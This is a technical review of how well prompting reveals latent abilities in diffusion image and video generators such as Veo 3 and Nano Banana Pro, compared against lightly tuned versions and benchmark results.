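Overprompting means asking for more of an attribute than the training prompts specified. Park and colleagues tried the ordinary blue and four stronger blues, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the highest accuracy that any of the five produced.

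The latent intervention changes the model's internal version of the prompt. Part of the generator converts the prompt into an embedding h, a longer list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. The intervention has four steps:

1. Embed a prompt with a very strong blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), to get a "blue" direction.
2. Project h onto that direction. The result, h_blue, is the part of h that already points towards blue.
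3. Find h_large in the same way, using a prompt for a large circle.
4. Replace h with h + α h_blue − β h_large, and generate the picture as usual.

The researchers tried four values of α between 0.1 and 4, and four values of β between 0.1 and 1.

With ordinary prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 of 20,000 training steps, and others failed. With either intervention, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases, in which the model first acquires an ability that only an intervention brings out and then learns to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability.

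The interventions probably didn't teach the model anything. They don't change its weights, and choosing one of 16 settings adds at most four bits of information. They also failed on copies of the model saved before the turn, even though the same adjustments were available. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to strengthen a prompt's influence on the picture, likewise helped only after the turn.

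But the hidden ability may be modest. The classifier accepts any small circle that it labels blue, so the test doesn't check whether the model can produce the shade given in the ordinary prompt. Perhaps the model had learned to vary colour and size separately but still responded too weakly to the colour in the prompt, and the interventions made up for this with a stronger colour signal. This is close to Park and colleagues' own view that the second phase aligns the prompt with the model's internal representations. They tested that view by taking the part that embeds the prompt from the model at the end of training and putting it into copies saved earlier. For some seeds, ordinary prompts then worked at about the same point in training as the interventions, but for others they didn't, so this explanation doesn't fit every run.

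Incomplete labels had a similar effect. In another experiment, the model trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but no blue triangles. Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles. Overprompting then reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. When they removed "red" from all of those prompts, a request for a blue triangle produced a red one.

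A tester using ordinary prompts on the circle model at 7,000 steps would have concluded that it couldn't make small blue circles, although changing three numbers in the prompt was enough to produce them. In the runs where ordinary prompts never worked, later tests with those prompts would have led to the same wrong conclusion. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy curve clearly showed that the model had gained the ability. Overprompting doesn't require access to the weights, so an ordinary user could have found the ability before the tester if the interface accepted unusual values.

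Park and colleagues also conclude that before the turn, no way of prompting can produce the missing combination. This is harder to establish because they tested only some methods, but the agreement between several methods on the timing is some evidence for it.

### Faces and Stable Diffusion

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs with labels such as "female", "smiling" and "wearing a hat". Park and colleagues trained the same kind of model on 64 × 64 versions of the photographs, leaving out women with hats. After 2 million steps, ordinary prompts for a woman with a hat still mostly produced women without hats. With latent interventions, accuracy on the missing combination began to rise at around 500,000 steps. The hidden phase lasted for at least three quarters of training, much longer than in the circle experiment.

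This evidence is weaker, though. It comes from one pair of attributes, and real photographs differ in many ways that the labels don't record. The researchers also couldn't calculate the concept signal, because no known program generates the faces. In a second experiment, they left out smiling women. The main text says that the model learned to generalise to them, but the appendix says that it had not fully done so after 2 million steps. (The Decoder credits the latent interventions with producing smiling women, but the paper reports them for women with hats.)

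The evidence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weaker still. Park and colleagues show in a single figure that overprompting can improve unusual combinations, but they give no success rate. The Decoder mentions a triangular credit card as an example. Nobody removed such cards from the training data, so the example can't show that the model combined concepts that appeared only separately in that data. It does suggest that a stronger prompt can get a large model to produce combinations that an ordinary prompt doesn't, as many users of image generators would expect.

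### Results from other groups

The closest independent test is *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025). Its pictures show one coloured shape partly behind another, with short captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". In one experiment, the rear shape in the training pictures was blue if and only if it was a circle. Ordinary prompts could not separate the two attributes, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, did so with moderately high accuracy. In another experiment, no training picture had a square in front. Prompts failed to produce a red triangle visible behind a square, but steering the embedded caption succeeded more than half of the time.

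However, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fit the steering vector to pictures of the combination they want the model to generate. For their captions, the vector has 10 × 512 = 5,120 adjustable numbers, compared with Park and colleagues' two, so fitting it could have taught the model part of the answer. The best evidence against this comes from their experiments with incomplete captions, which suggest that a fitted vector can't supply whatever the model lacks. When the training captions left out attributes, the same fitting procedure did little better than ordinary prompts, and average accuracy fell below 30% for models whose captions named fewer than two of the four attributes.

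When they removed only one of their 54 combinations from the training data, steering uncovered no hidden ability, because ordinary prompts produced the missing combination at least as well. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering often turned unrelated pictures into beakers, but it rarely made a person walk to the left and sometimes turned the person to the right.

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) object to toy settings like the one Park and colleagues used, which shows a single object and has prompts with continuous colour values. These values cover the possible combinations much more densely than real captions do. They instead trained models of about 90 million parameters on scenes with up to ten objects and gave each attribute as one of ten separate labels. As they left more of the 100 possible pairs out of training, accuracy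 on the missing pairs fell, most sharply for objects' relative positions. More training data helped but did not remove the problem.

This is a good reason not to assume that every diffusion model learns to recombine what it has seen. It is weaker evidence about hidden abilities, because Jeong and colleagues scored only what the models made from ordinary inputs. An intervention might have made the models succeed in some of the cases where they failed. In Park and colleagues' experiment with hats, which also used separate labels instead of continuous values, the ordinary prompt failed but the intervention worked.

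The number of combinations in the training data may explain much of the disagreement. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models on coloured shapes, then requested colour-shape pairs left out of training. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. In Park and colleagues' experiment, blue circles appear in only one size and small circles in only one colour. Ordinary prompts may therefore be unusually likely to fail in their setting, and a broader training set might shorten or remove the hidden phase.

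Sethi and colleagues' results also suggest that overprompting works only within limits, because it relies on models responding sensibly to values outside the training range. Their models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. All three runs still drew circles correctly at 24 pixels, but all three failed from 27. Pushing one attribute too far can also spoil another. When the researchers requested positions outside the training range, accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, even though the sizes were within the range. A failed overprompt is therefore poor evidence that an ability is missing. The outcome also depends partly on luck, as ten runs trained with the same recipe to draw rotated arrows showed. Four handled every angle outside the training range well, three made moderate errors and three failed badly near the most distant angle.

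None of these groups repeated the interventions on copies of a model saved at successive points in training, so the evidence for the 2,000-step gap comes only from Park and colleagues' five runs, for which they report no significance tests. Their model is also tiny and trains in about 20 minutes on one GPU. Most importantly for perception, a small blue circle is still a picture of the kind the model was trained to make. Estimating depth from a photograph has a different input and output, so the circle experiment can't show whether an image generator will do it when asked.

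## Veo 3: vision tasks solved by prompting alone

Google's Veo 3 learned to make realistic video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) used only pictures and written instructions to prompt it for edge drawings, object masks and solved mazes, which look nothing like realistic video. The researchers work at Google DeepMind but used Google's public developer interface.

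### A first frame and an instruction

Each test starts with a picture, which Veo 3 uses as the first frame of its video, and a prompt that describes how the scene should change. In the prompt for an edge drawing, for example, all edges turn into black outlines and the objects then fade away. The model returns eight seconds of video at 24 frames per second, and the answer can appear in any of the 192 frames.

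Wiedemer and colleagues ran Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and judged for themselves whether each video solved the task. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve tries, drew edges in eleven, separated the objects in a photograph in four and led a mouse through a maze in two. The researchers take any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. Twelve failures would not rule out an ability, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all twelve tries 28% of the time.

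They then tested seven tasks on larger sets of images, usually generating ten videos per image with Veo 3 and ten with its predecessor, Veo 2. These tests required 17,640 videos, bringing the total to 18,384. The table shows four of the results.

| Task | Test images | Veo 3, best of ten tries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 50 photographs | 0.77 | 0.90 (specialist model) |
| Segmentation | 50 photographs | 0.74 | 0.73 (Nano Banana) |
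| Lining up the right number of animals | 54 pictures | 93% | 69% (random guessing) |
| Solving 5 × 5 mazes | 50 mazes | 78% | 14% (Veo 2) |

The edge score combines the share of drawn edges that are correct with the share of true edges that the model found. It may be somewhat too low, because Veo 3 outlined leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had skipped. The segmentation score is the mean IoU over the annotated objects. This test was easy because each photograph had only one to three large objects, and the scoring matched each object with the generated region that fitted it best, so extra regions did not lower the score. The 93% score on the animal test is less impressive than it looks. Each picture showed between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and ten guesses include the right number 69% of the time.

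Depth and surface normals were among the failures. The prompt for depth asked for lighter colours nearby and darker ones far away, following a colour scale at the edge of the picture. Veo 3 did little more than separate the foreground from the background. Its surface normals were inconsistent, with different colours on two cubes in the same scene. Yet King and colleagues' trained readout got accurate indoor depth from Veo 3's activations, which suggests a large elicitation gap. The position paper *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (Sminchisescu, 2026) argues more generally that when a model can only answer in photorealistic video, much of the geometry it has learned doesn't show in its output.

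### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The maze score counts a maze as solved if at least one of ten videos shows a red circle reaching a green one without crossing a wall. A program checks the path frame by frame. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Veo 3, setting this to 0.78 with k = 10 gives p = 1 − 0.22^(1/10), or about 14% per try. For Veo 2, a score of 14% in ten tries gives about 1.5% per try. On these assumptions, Veo 3 fails at a typical maze about six times out of seven. It's about nine times as likely as Veo 2 to solve one on a single try, although its ten-try score is less than six times as high.

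But mazes are not equally hard. If Veo 3 always solved 78% of them and never solved the others, it would score 78% with one try or with ten. If it instead solved half of the mazes 40% of the time and the other half 8% of the time, its ten-try score would still be 78%, but its average success rate per try would be 24%. A ten-try score of 78% is compatible with any average from 14% to 78%. The average is lowest when all mazes are equally hard, because repeated successes on an easy maze raise the average without raising the ten-try score.

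How much difficulty varies between mazes also affects how much more tries would help. Twenty tries would solve 95% of the mazes if all were equally hard, 91% in the example with two halves, and still 78% in the all-or-nothing case. Wiedemer and colleagues report that scores kept rising up to ten tries with no sign of a plateau. This counts against the all-or-nothing case, but ten tries aren't enough to show where scores would level off.

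Taking a majority vote over more tries doesn't correct a consistent mistake. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to apply the change shown in one pair of objects to a new object. It did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations because it tended to use the wrong axis. Adding more tries to the vote lowered its score.

Repeated tries are also useful only to someone who can recognise a success. Anyone can check a path through a maze, but the segmentation score of 0.74 comes from comparing all 1,920 frames of ten videos with the correct masks and keeping the best. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore also report scores for the last frame, which a user can pick without knowing the answer. Those scores may understate the model's ability, since Veo 3 often keeps changing the scene after it has finished the task. They found it helped to give the model something harmless to animate,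 such as a spinning colour wheel, or to ask for a red dot when the task was complete.

### How much the wording matters

The segmentation prompt asked for a plain background behind the coloured objects. Veo 3 scored 0.74 with a green background and 0.66 with a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many green screens in training.

The effect was much larger in a test of symmetry. Veo 3 received a grid with a pattern on its left half and had to draw the mirror image on the right, with every cell correct. The researchers tested ten prompts on 25 recognisable shapes and 25 patterns of randomly coloured cells. Depending on the prompt, success ranged from 8% to 48% on the shapes and from 4% to 68% on the random patterns.

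The 64-point gap is partly due to a bad prompt. The prompt that scored 4% asked the model to complete the pattern but didn't mention symmetry, and nobody could infer the right answer from random cells. But another prompt, which called the model "a master symmetry solver" and told it to mirror the left side along the vertical axis, scored only 8%. The best prompt, which began "Instantly reflect this pattern", scored 68%, so two prompts that both state the task clearly still differ by 60 points.

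Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are therefore a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, even for the tasks it failed. A maze could be shown as a black-and-white grid, a video game or an apartment seen from above, and they tried only a few of the possibilities. The argument is sound for failures, since a different prompt might have worked, but it holds for successes only if the video model itself produced the answer and the test scored it correctly.

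### Other explanations for the successes

Wiedemer and colleagues say that Veo 3 had no explicit training for any of the perception tasks except removing noise. But they don't describe its training data in any detail, and web videos include demonstrations of edge detection, coloured masks and solved mazes. Veo 3's training data may therefore have included many examples of these tasks, as Qwen-Edit-2511's did for depth estimation. That would make the model's skills less surprising, but it would still have them.

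A second complication is that a language model rewrites each prompt before the video generator receives it. The language model could solve a puzzle and put the solution into the new prompt. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably explains the results on 4 × 4 Sudokus, which the system solved in eight of twelve tries. For mazes, symmetry and steering a robot to a target, they gave the starting picture to a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not solve the tasks reliably.

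This check makes it unlikely that the rewriter accounts for most of the maze results. But an unreliable model may still succeed occasionally, and one success in ten was enough to count a maze as solved. Running the same prompts with the rewriter switched off would be a more direct test. The edge and segmentation results are less open to this doubt, since a written prompt can hardly specify the exact outline of every object. Whether the rewriter or the video model solved a task matters for the claim that video models can reason, but it doesn't matter much for judging what customers can do with the product, because they get the rewriter too.

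The results of the 62-task survey also depend on what the researchers counted as a success. One prompt asked for a person to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium. The person used a tool to get it out in eleven of twelve videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them. The success rate is 92% if passing through the glass is allowed and 8% if it isn't. The maze and symmetry tests avoid this problem because a program scored them.

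### Do the frames work like steps of reasoning?

Wiedemer and colleagues introduce the term "chain-of-frames" for the idea that a video model can work through a problem by changing the scene a little in each frame, much as a language model does better when it writes out intermediate steps. On mazes, they compare Veo 3 with Nano Banana, which draws the whole path in one picture. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones. This fits the idea, but the two models differ in many other ways.

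*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by testing more than 30 generators on a shared set of tasks. Video generators were strongest on tasks that required keeping track of a changing scene. In generators that alternate between text and pictures, corrupting or replacing an intermediate picture changed the final answer in predictable ways, so these models use those pictures to reach their answers.

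However, video diffusion models usually denoise all the frames of a clip together, so they don't finish the first frame before starting on the last. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei et al., 2026) examined unfinished videos from four open models to see when the solution took shape. At every stage, a wrong solution turned into a right one in fewer than 1% of cases. Between steps 4 and 10 of 40, the models replaced one wrong solution with another in 23% of cases, and in the second half of denoising the solution stayed the same 91% of the time. At least in these four models, the solution seems to form early and rarely improve.

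### The MME-CoF benchmark

A month after the Veo 3 study, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that the models were not yet ready. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items in 12 categories, including geometry, counting, charts and medical images. Each model made six videos per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Veo 3 averaged 1.45, and OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72. Veo 3 scored 1.89 for visual stability but only 0.54 for following instructions.

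Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 could locate conspicuous objects and follow short, simple paths. It often missed small objects in cluttered scenes, and it lost track of long routes with many branches. The researchers conclude that the model copies familiar patterns more than it applies general principles.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Guo and colleagues average over six videos, while Wiedemer and colleagues often report the best of ten. A model that solves every item one time in seven would score poorly in the first study and well in the second. Guo and colleagues test whether the model is reliable, and their low averages are good evidence that it isn't, but weak evidence that Veo 3 lacks the abilities, especially given how strongly its results depend on the prompt.

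The scores also depend on Gemini's judgement. Xu and colleagues tested newer AI models as judges of visual reasoning and found that they miscounted, overlooked small details and misunderstood the rules of the tasks. In a test by He and colleagues, their own AI judge agreed with people 73% of the time about which of two videos was better. Small differences in MME-CoF scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

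A larger successor, *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has 303 items and scores the share of necessary steps that appear in each video. Veo 3.1 reached about 56% and Sora 2 about 50%. Qi and colleagues also tried adding written hints about the steps. These raised Sora 2's score on items about visual details from 40.3% to 68.1%, but the researchers warn that such gains are often superficial and that models may invent events to match the hint. A hint that describes the solution is also a poor way to elicit an ability, because it supplies part of what the test should measure.

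### Tests of physics

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues compare generated videos with real ones instead of using AI judges. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, came out before Veo 3, and three of its five authors later worked on the Veo 3 study. The team filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice each and from three angles. A model receives the beginning of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated video is as close to the real one as a second recording of the same experiment.

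VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models tested, at 29.5. The original Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real footage. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models. The sample is small, and some of Sora's low score came from cuts between camera shots, which it was prompted to avoid. But the result is a good reason not to infer from a convincing video that a model understands physics.

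Even this benchmark was sensitive to wording. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) judged 69 of the benchmark's 198 prompts unclear or wrong. Rewriting the prompts to suit each model raised the scores of five of the six newer models they tested. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the camera in its videos stopped moving. However, some of the new prompts may give away too much. One originally described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, and the new version describes the ball hitting the duck. The researchers also removed irrelevant movements from the reference videos, which lowered every model's score. With all the corrections, the open model Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

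Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. When a model runs on its developer's servers, test results may therefore not apply to the model people use under the same name six months later.

Scores on Physics-IQ have risen since the first tests. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports a score of 45.6 on the original scale, although that model had additional fine-tuning. *MMGR* (2025) tested Veo 3 on everyday physics and rated 88% of its videos as visually realistic but 71% as physically accurate. Only 51% met all the criteria, compared with 70% for Sora 2. In *PhyGround* (2026), the newer Veo 3.1 tied with Wan 2.2, and the models overall did worst on the movement of solid objects.

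### Later video models

By August 2026, several models had overtaken the Veo series on visual puzzles. In a test by He and colleagues, nine models attempted 27 tasks, such as untying a knot or moving a car through a maze. The researchers multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules along the way, so a video that jumps straight to the right ending gets little credit. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored 51.0 out of 100, compared with 44.4 for MiniMax-H3, 44.0 for Kling 3.0, 36.7 for Sora 2 and 32.0 for Veo 3.1.

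These numbers can't show how close video models are to solving visual puzzles in general, because He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model solved an easy version and at least one failed. That made middling scores likely. The ranking of the models is more informative, but it also depends on how the tasks look. It changed when the researchers redrew four tasks as line drawings, and the open models were especially sensitive to the change. Wiedemer and colleagues had also advised making abstract tasks look realistic, but their own mazes were plain black-and-white grids.

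He and colleagues also wrote prompts that described the full solution, to test whether the models failed because they couldn't work it out. Some models, mainly the commercial ones, improved, but only slightly. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in carrying out a known solution on screen, so a failed video is poor evidence about whether the model could have found the solution.

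## Nano Banana Pro before and after a small amount of tuning

Using only prompts, researchers got crude depth and inconsistent surface normals from Veo 3, and they had no tuned version to compare it with. Researchers have tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, both with and without tuning. In April 2026, Gabeur and colleagues at Google DeepMind published scores for a tuned version called Vision Banana. In September, Di and colleagues published ProbeGen, a benchmark on which they tested the untuned model and its rivals using only prompts. The two teams used different prompts, images and scoring rules, so subtracting one score from the other gives only a rough estimate of the elicitation gap.

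### How Google DeepMind tuned the model

Gabeur and colleagues continued training Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a very small proportion of vision-task examples. Each example pairs a photograph and an instruction with a picture that a program can decode. If the instruction is to colour the skateboard pure yellow, the program selects every pixel close to that yellow. For semantic segmentation, the instruction gives a colour for each class, and the program assigns each pixel to the class with the nearest colour.

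Instance segmentation is harder because nobody knows in advance how many objects there are. The model therefore chooses a different colour for each object. The program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, then discards specks smaller than 0.02% of the image and the thin halos that generators tend to draw around objects. All the tasks use the same weights, and only the instruction changes.

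Other Google models produced the training masks by labelling pictures collected from the web. The depths and surface normals came from rendering software, which stores the exact position of every surface.

Gabeur and colleagues call the tuning lightweight, but they don't disclose the ratio or the number of examples. Even a low ratio can mean many examples, since 1% of a run with 100 million pictures would be a million examples. Two teams have since published open rebuilds, both titled *Open Vision Banana*, one using Qwen-Image-2.1 and the other FLUX.2. The Qwen team lists the optimiser, the training schedule and the image resolution among the other details Google left out.

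This makes it hard to check the claim that the tuning only taught the model how to format its answers. The source of the masks is also a problem, because a generator trained on masks from a good segmentation model can learn how to segment as well as which colours to use.

Human raters compared pictures from the tuned and untuned models. The tuned model won 53.5% of comparisons for pictures made from text and 47.8% for edited pictures, where 50% would mean no difference, so it had clearly kept its ability to make pictures. The win rates are weak evidence that the model learned little about vision, because the training mix included original data, which would help preserve its ability to make pictures however much it learned.

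### Writing a distance as a colour

Distances have no upper limit, while a colour channel stops at 255. Gabeur and colleagues therefore compress each distance d, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 − d/(λc))^(λ + 1)

Here λ controls the shape of the curve and c its scale. They set λ to −3 and c to 10/3, so λc is −10 and the formula becomes:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)^−2

A surface 2 metres away gets a value of 0.31 (1 − 1/1.44), and one 10 metres away gets 0.75 (1 − 1/4). Half of the range covers distances below 4.1 metres, and the last quarter covers everything beyond 10 metres. Gabeur and colleagues chose this mapping because precision usually matters more for nearby objects, for example when a robot has to grasp something.

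The compressed number is then mapped to a position on a path through the colour cube, whose axes are red, green and blue. The path runs from black to white along seven edges, and only one channel changes on each edge. A distance of 10 metres is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 edges along the path, a quarter of the way down the sixth edge. Each edge has 255 steps, so the path has 1,785, compared with 255 for a grey picture. At 10 metres, one step on the path covers about 2 centimetres of distance, while one step of grey would cover about 16.

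To read a distance back, the program finds the point u on the path that is closest to the pixel's colour and reverses the formula:

d = 10 × ((1 − u)^(−1/2) − 1)

For u = 0.75, this gives 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 metres. The same colour error causes a larger distance error for points farther away. If the model's colour is 0.02 too far along the path, 10 metres becomes 10.9 metres, but 50 metres becomes 103 metres.

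An untuned model has had no chance to learn this colour code. *Open Vision Banana*, from the Qwen team, asked its untuned generator for a depth map in these colours, and only 7.2% of pixels on a standard indoor benchmark came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The prompt named the colour scheme without explaining it, so this score is almost no evidence about how well the generator judges depth.

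### Vision Banana against the specialists

The table compares Vision Banana with three leading specialist models: SAM 3 for segmentation, Depth Anything 3 for depth and Lotus-2 for surface normals. All results are zero-shot transfer, with one exception for Lotus-2 noted below.

| Task | Score | Vision Banana | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring segmentation (RefCOCOg) | cIoU | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
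| Reasoning segmentation (ReasonSeg) | gIoU | 79.3 (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Semantic segmentation of streets (Cityscapes) | mIoU | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Depth in metres, four datasets | delta-1 | 92.9% | 91.8% (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface normals, four datasets | Mean error | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) |

Vision Banana is ahead in every row, but its depth and normals results vary across the datasets behind the averages. Depth Anything 3 was better on NYUv2, a standard set of indoor scenes, and on KITTI, a set of street scenes. Vision Banana's lead comes mostly from the indoor part of DIODE, where it got 91.7% of pixels within the 1.25 factor and Depth Anything 3 got 83.8%. On nuScenes, another set of street scenes, Vision Banana got only 64.3%, while the specialist UniK3D got 84.0%. The four-dataset average excludes nuScenes because Depth Anything 3 has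 no result there. Vision Banana does, however, work without information about the camera, such as its focal length, which Depth Anything 3 relies on.

Vision Banana's lead on surface normals comes entirely from DIODE. Lotus-2 had a lower mean error on the other three datasets, though it had trained on one of them. On each dataset, at least one specialist had a lower mean error than Vision Banana. Vision Banana has the best average because it did not do very badly on any indoor dataset, while each specialist did on at least one. This average is still impressive for a general image generator.

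The largest apparent success is on SA-Co/Gold, a test of instance segmentation in which most of the phrases describe something that isn't in the picture. Gabeur and colleagues had not tuned Vision Banana to return empty masks, so they used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to check first whether the object was there. The combined score multiplies the quality of the masks by the accuracy of these checks. Vision Banana with Gemini scored 47.5, compared with 21.3 for DINO-X, a specialist model that was not trained on this dataset. But their scores for mask quality alone were 56.0 and 55.2, so nearly all of the difference came from Gemini. SAM 3, which was trained on the dataset, scored 54.1 overall.

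### The untuned generators in ProbeGen

ProbeGen tests 20 models on 500 images from each of 11 existing benchmarks. Di and colleagues gave every generator the same prompts and took one output per test image, so no model benefited from repeated tries as Veo 3 did. They asked for white-on-black masks, grey depth maps and red dots on the objects to count.

| Model | ReasonSeg, gIoU | RefCOCOg, cIoU | Paintings, gIoU | Manga, gIoU | NYUv2 depth, AbsRel × 100 | Counting, MAE |
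|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 67.1 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 63.9 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 34.7 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 25.2 | 22.8 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 5.6 | failed |
| FLUX.2-dev | 21.8 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 9.2 | failed | failed |
| Seedream-5.0 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 33.9 | 13.9 | failed | failed |
| Best specialist tested | 62.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 18.0 | 4.5 | 16.7 |

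The two Nano Banana models beat the specialists on ReasonSeg, whose phrases require reasoning to interpret, and on paintings and manga, which look different from the photographs that specialists mostly train on. The specialists were much better at depth estimation and better at ordinary referring segmentation, although the best of them had trained on that segmentation benchmark.

In counting, the three generators that could do the task beat the specialist. The two Nano Banana models also beat GPT-5.4, one of three language models that answered with a number. The best language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, was off by 4.4 objects on average, but it made some very large mistakes in crowded scenes. Nano Banana 2 did better than Gemini on root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes more (15.5 against 23.7).

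Generators are also slow. Nano Banana Pro took about 50 seconds per depth map through Google's interface, including network delays. Depth Anything V2 made 828 depth maps a minute on one GPU and used 3.5 GB of memory, while Qwen-Edit-2511 made 1.5 a minute and used 62 GB. Someone who only wants depth maps has little reason to use an image generator.

### Comparing the two sets of scores

| Test | Nano Banana Pro, prompt-only | Vision Banana |
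|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg, gIoU | 70.2 | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| RefCOCOg, cIoU | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| NYUv2 depth, AbsRel × 100 | 12.3, after fitting scale and shift | 8.1, in metres |
| NYUv2 surface normals | no usable maps | 17.8° mean error |

The ReasonSeg scores differ by 9.1 points, but Vision Banana, the tuned model, received simpler prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned each puzzle-like phrase into a plain description, such as "the cow", so Vision Banana only had to find the object described. Nano Banana Pro received the original phrase.

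SAM 3's results suggest how much a helper model can matter. Gabeur and colleagues list a score of 77.0 for SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Di and colleagues got 62.5 when they paired it with a Qwen language model. That is a 14.5-point difference, though the images and the rest of the procedure also differed. Gemini's help could therefore explain the whole 9.1-point difference between the tuned and untuned generators.

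The RefCOCOg comparison doesn't involve a helper, but chance affects the scores. In an earlier version of ProbeGen with only 100 images per benchmark, Di and colleagues reported 74.9 for Nano Banana Pro, which is higher than Vision Banana's 73.8. With 500 images, Nano Banana Pro's score fell to 67.1. The larger sample is more trustworthy, so tuning probably did help, but the 6.7-point gap is an imprecise estimate of how much, because Nano Banana Pro's score changed by almost eight points between samples. That change is partly due to the metric, cIoU, which a few large objects can shift a lot. The gIoU on the same benchmark fell by only 3.2 points.

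The depth scoring favoured the untuned model, because Di and colleagues used the correct answers to set a scale and a shift for each image. The untuned model still had the larger error, so it is fairly safe to say that the tuned model did better, but less certain by how much. The prompt asked for brighter pixels nearby and darker ones far away, but didn't specify how brightness should fall with distance. Suppose a generator made brightness proportional to one divided by distance, a common convention, and got three points at 1, 2 and 4 metres exactly right. The best straight-line fit to the true distances would give 0.79, 2.64 and 3.57 metres, an AbsRel of 21 on the table's scale. Some of Nano Banana Pro's error may come from this kind of mismatch.

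Di and colleagues conclude that much of Vision Banana's success in segmentation probably comes from Nano Banana Pro itself. The scores support this, because the untuned model already gets 70.2 on ReasonSeg, which means it has most of the ability, whatever the true size of the remaining gap. A tester using only prompts would have somewhat underestimated the model's segmentation and noticeably underestimated its depth perception.

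### Surface normals

The same tester would have been badly wrong about surface normals, the directions that surfaces face. Di and colleagues asked generators to put the three components of each direction in the red, green and blue channels, and every generator failed. After tuning, Nano Banana Pro had a mean error of 15.5 degrees over three indoor datasets, the lowest average of any model in Google's comparison.

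The tuning may not be what taught the model about surface directions, because other image editors can estimate them without it. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, 2026) prompted three open image editors for normals without tuning them. On NYUv2, FireRed-Image-Edit had a mean error of 17.7 degrees, about the same as Vision Banana's 17.8. Qwen-Edit-2511, which is also in ProbeGen, had an error of 20.5 degrees. LongCat-Image-Edit tended to draw stylised pictures and had an error of 67.9 degrees.

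Liu and colleagues did two things that may explain their better results. Their prompt described the colours in words: pinkish red for surfaces facing left, light green for those facing up and light blue or purple for those facing the camera. They also allowed for a model having learned a different colour convention. They tried all 48 conventions (six ways to match three channels to three axes, times eight ways to choose the signs) on five images and used the best one for the whole test.

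A good map can score badly if it uses the wrong convention. If a model swaps left and right, it shows a wall turned 45 degrees to the left as turned 45 degrees to the right, which is a 90-degree error even though the model has judged the shape of the room correctly. Choosing one of 48 conventions supplies less than six bits of information, far too little to teach a model what surfaces look like.

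Neither team reports trying this correction on Nano Banana Pro. Its maps may have been wrong throughout, or partly right in an unexpected colour scheme. Even FireRed had a median error of 11.1 degrees, compared with 8.9 for Vision Banana, so the tuned model was more accurate at a typical pixel. The open editors may also have been trained on normal maps before their release. Still, a team that saw only the ProbeGen result for Qwen-Edit-2511 would have concluded that prompts could not get normals from it, when a different prompt and a short calibration could.

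### What a generator needs to succeed

Di and colleagues explain the successes and failures in ProbeGen by whether the generator finds the right target, keeps its picture aligned with the photograph, and follows the output format. A weakness in any one of these is enough for a task to fail.

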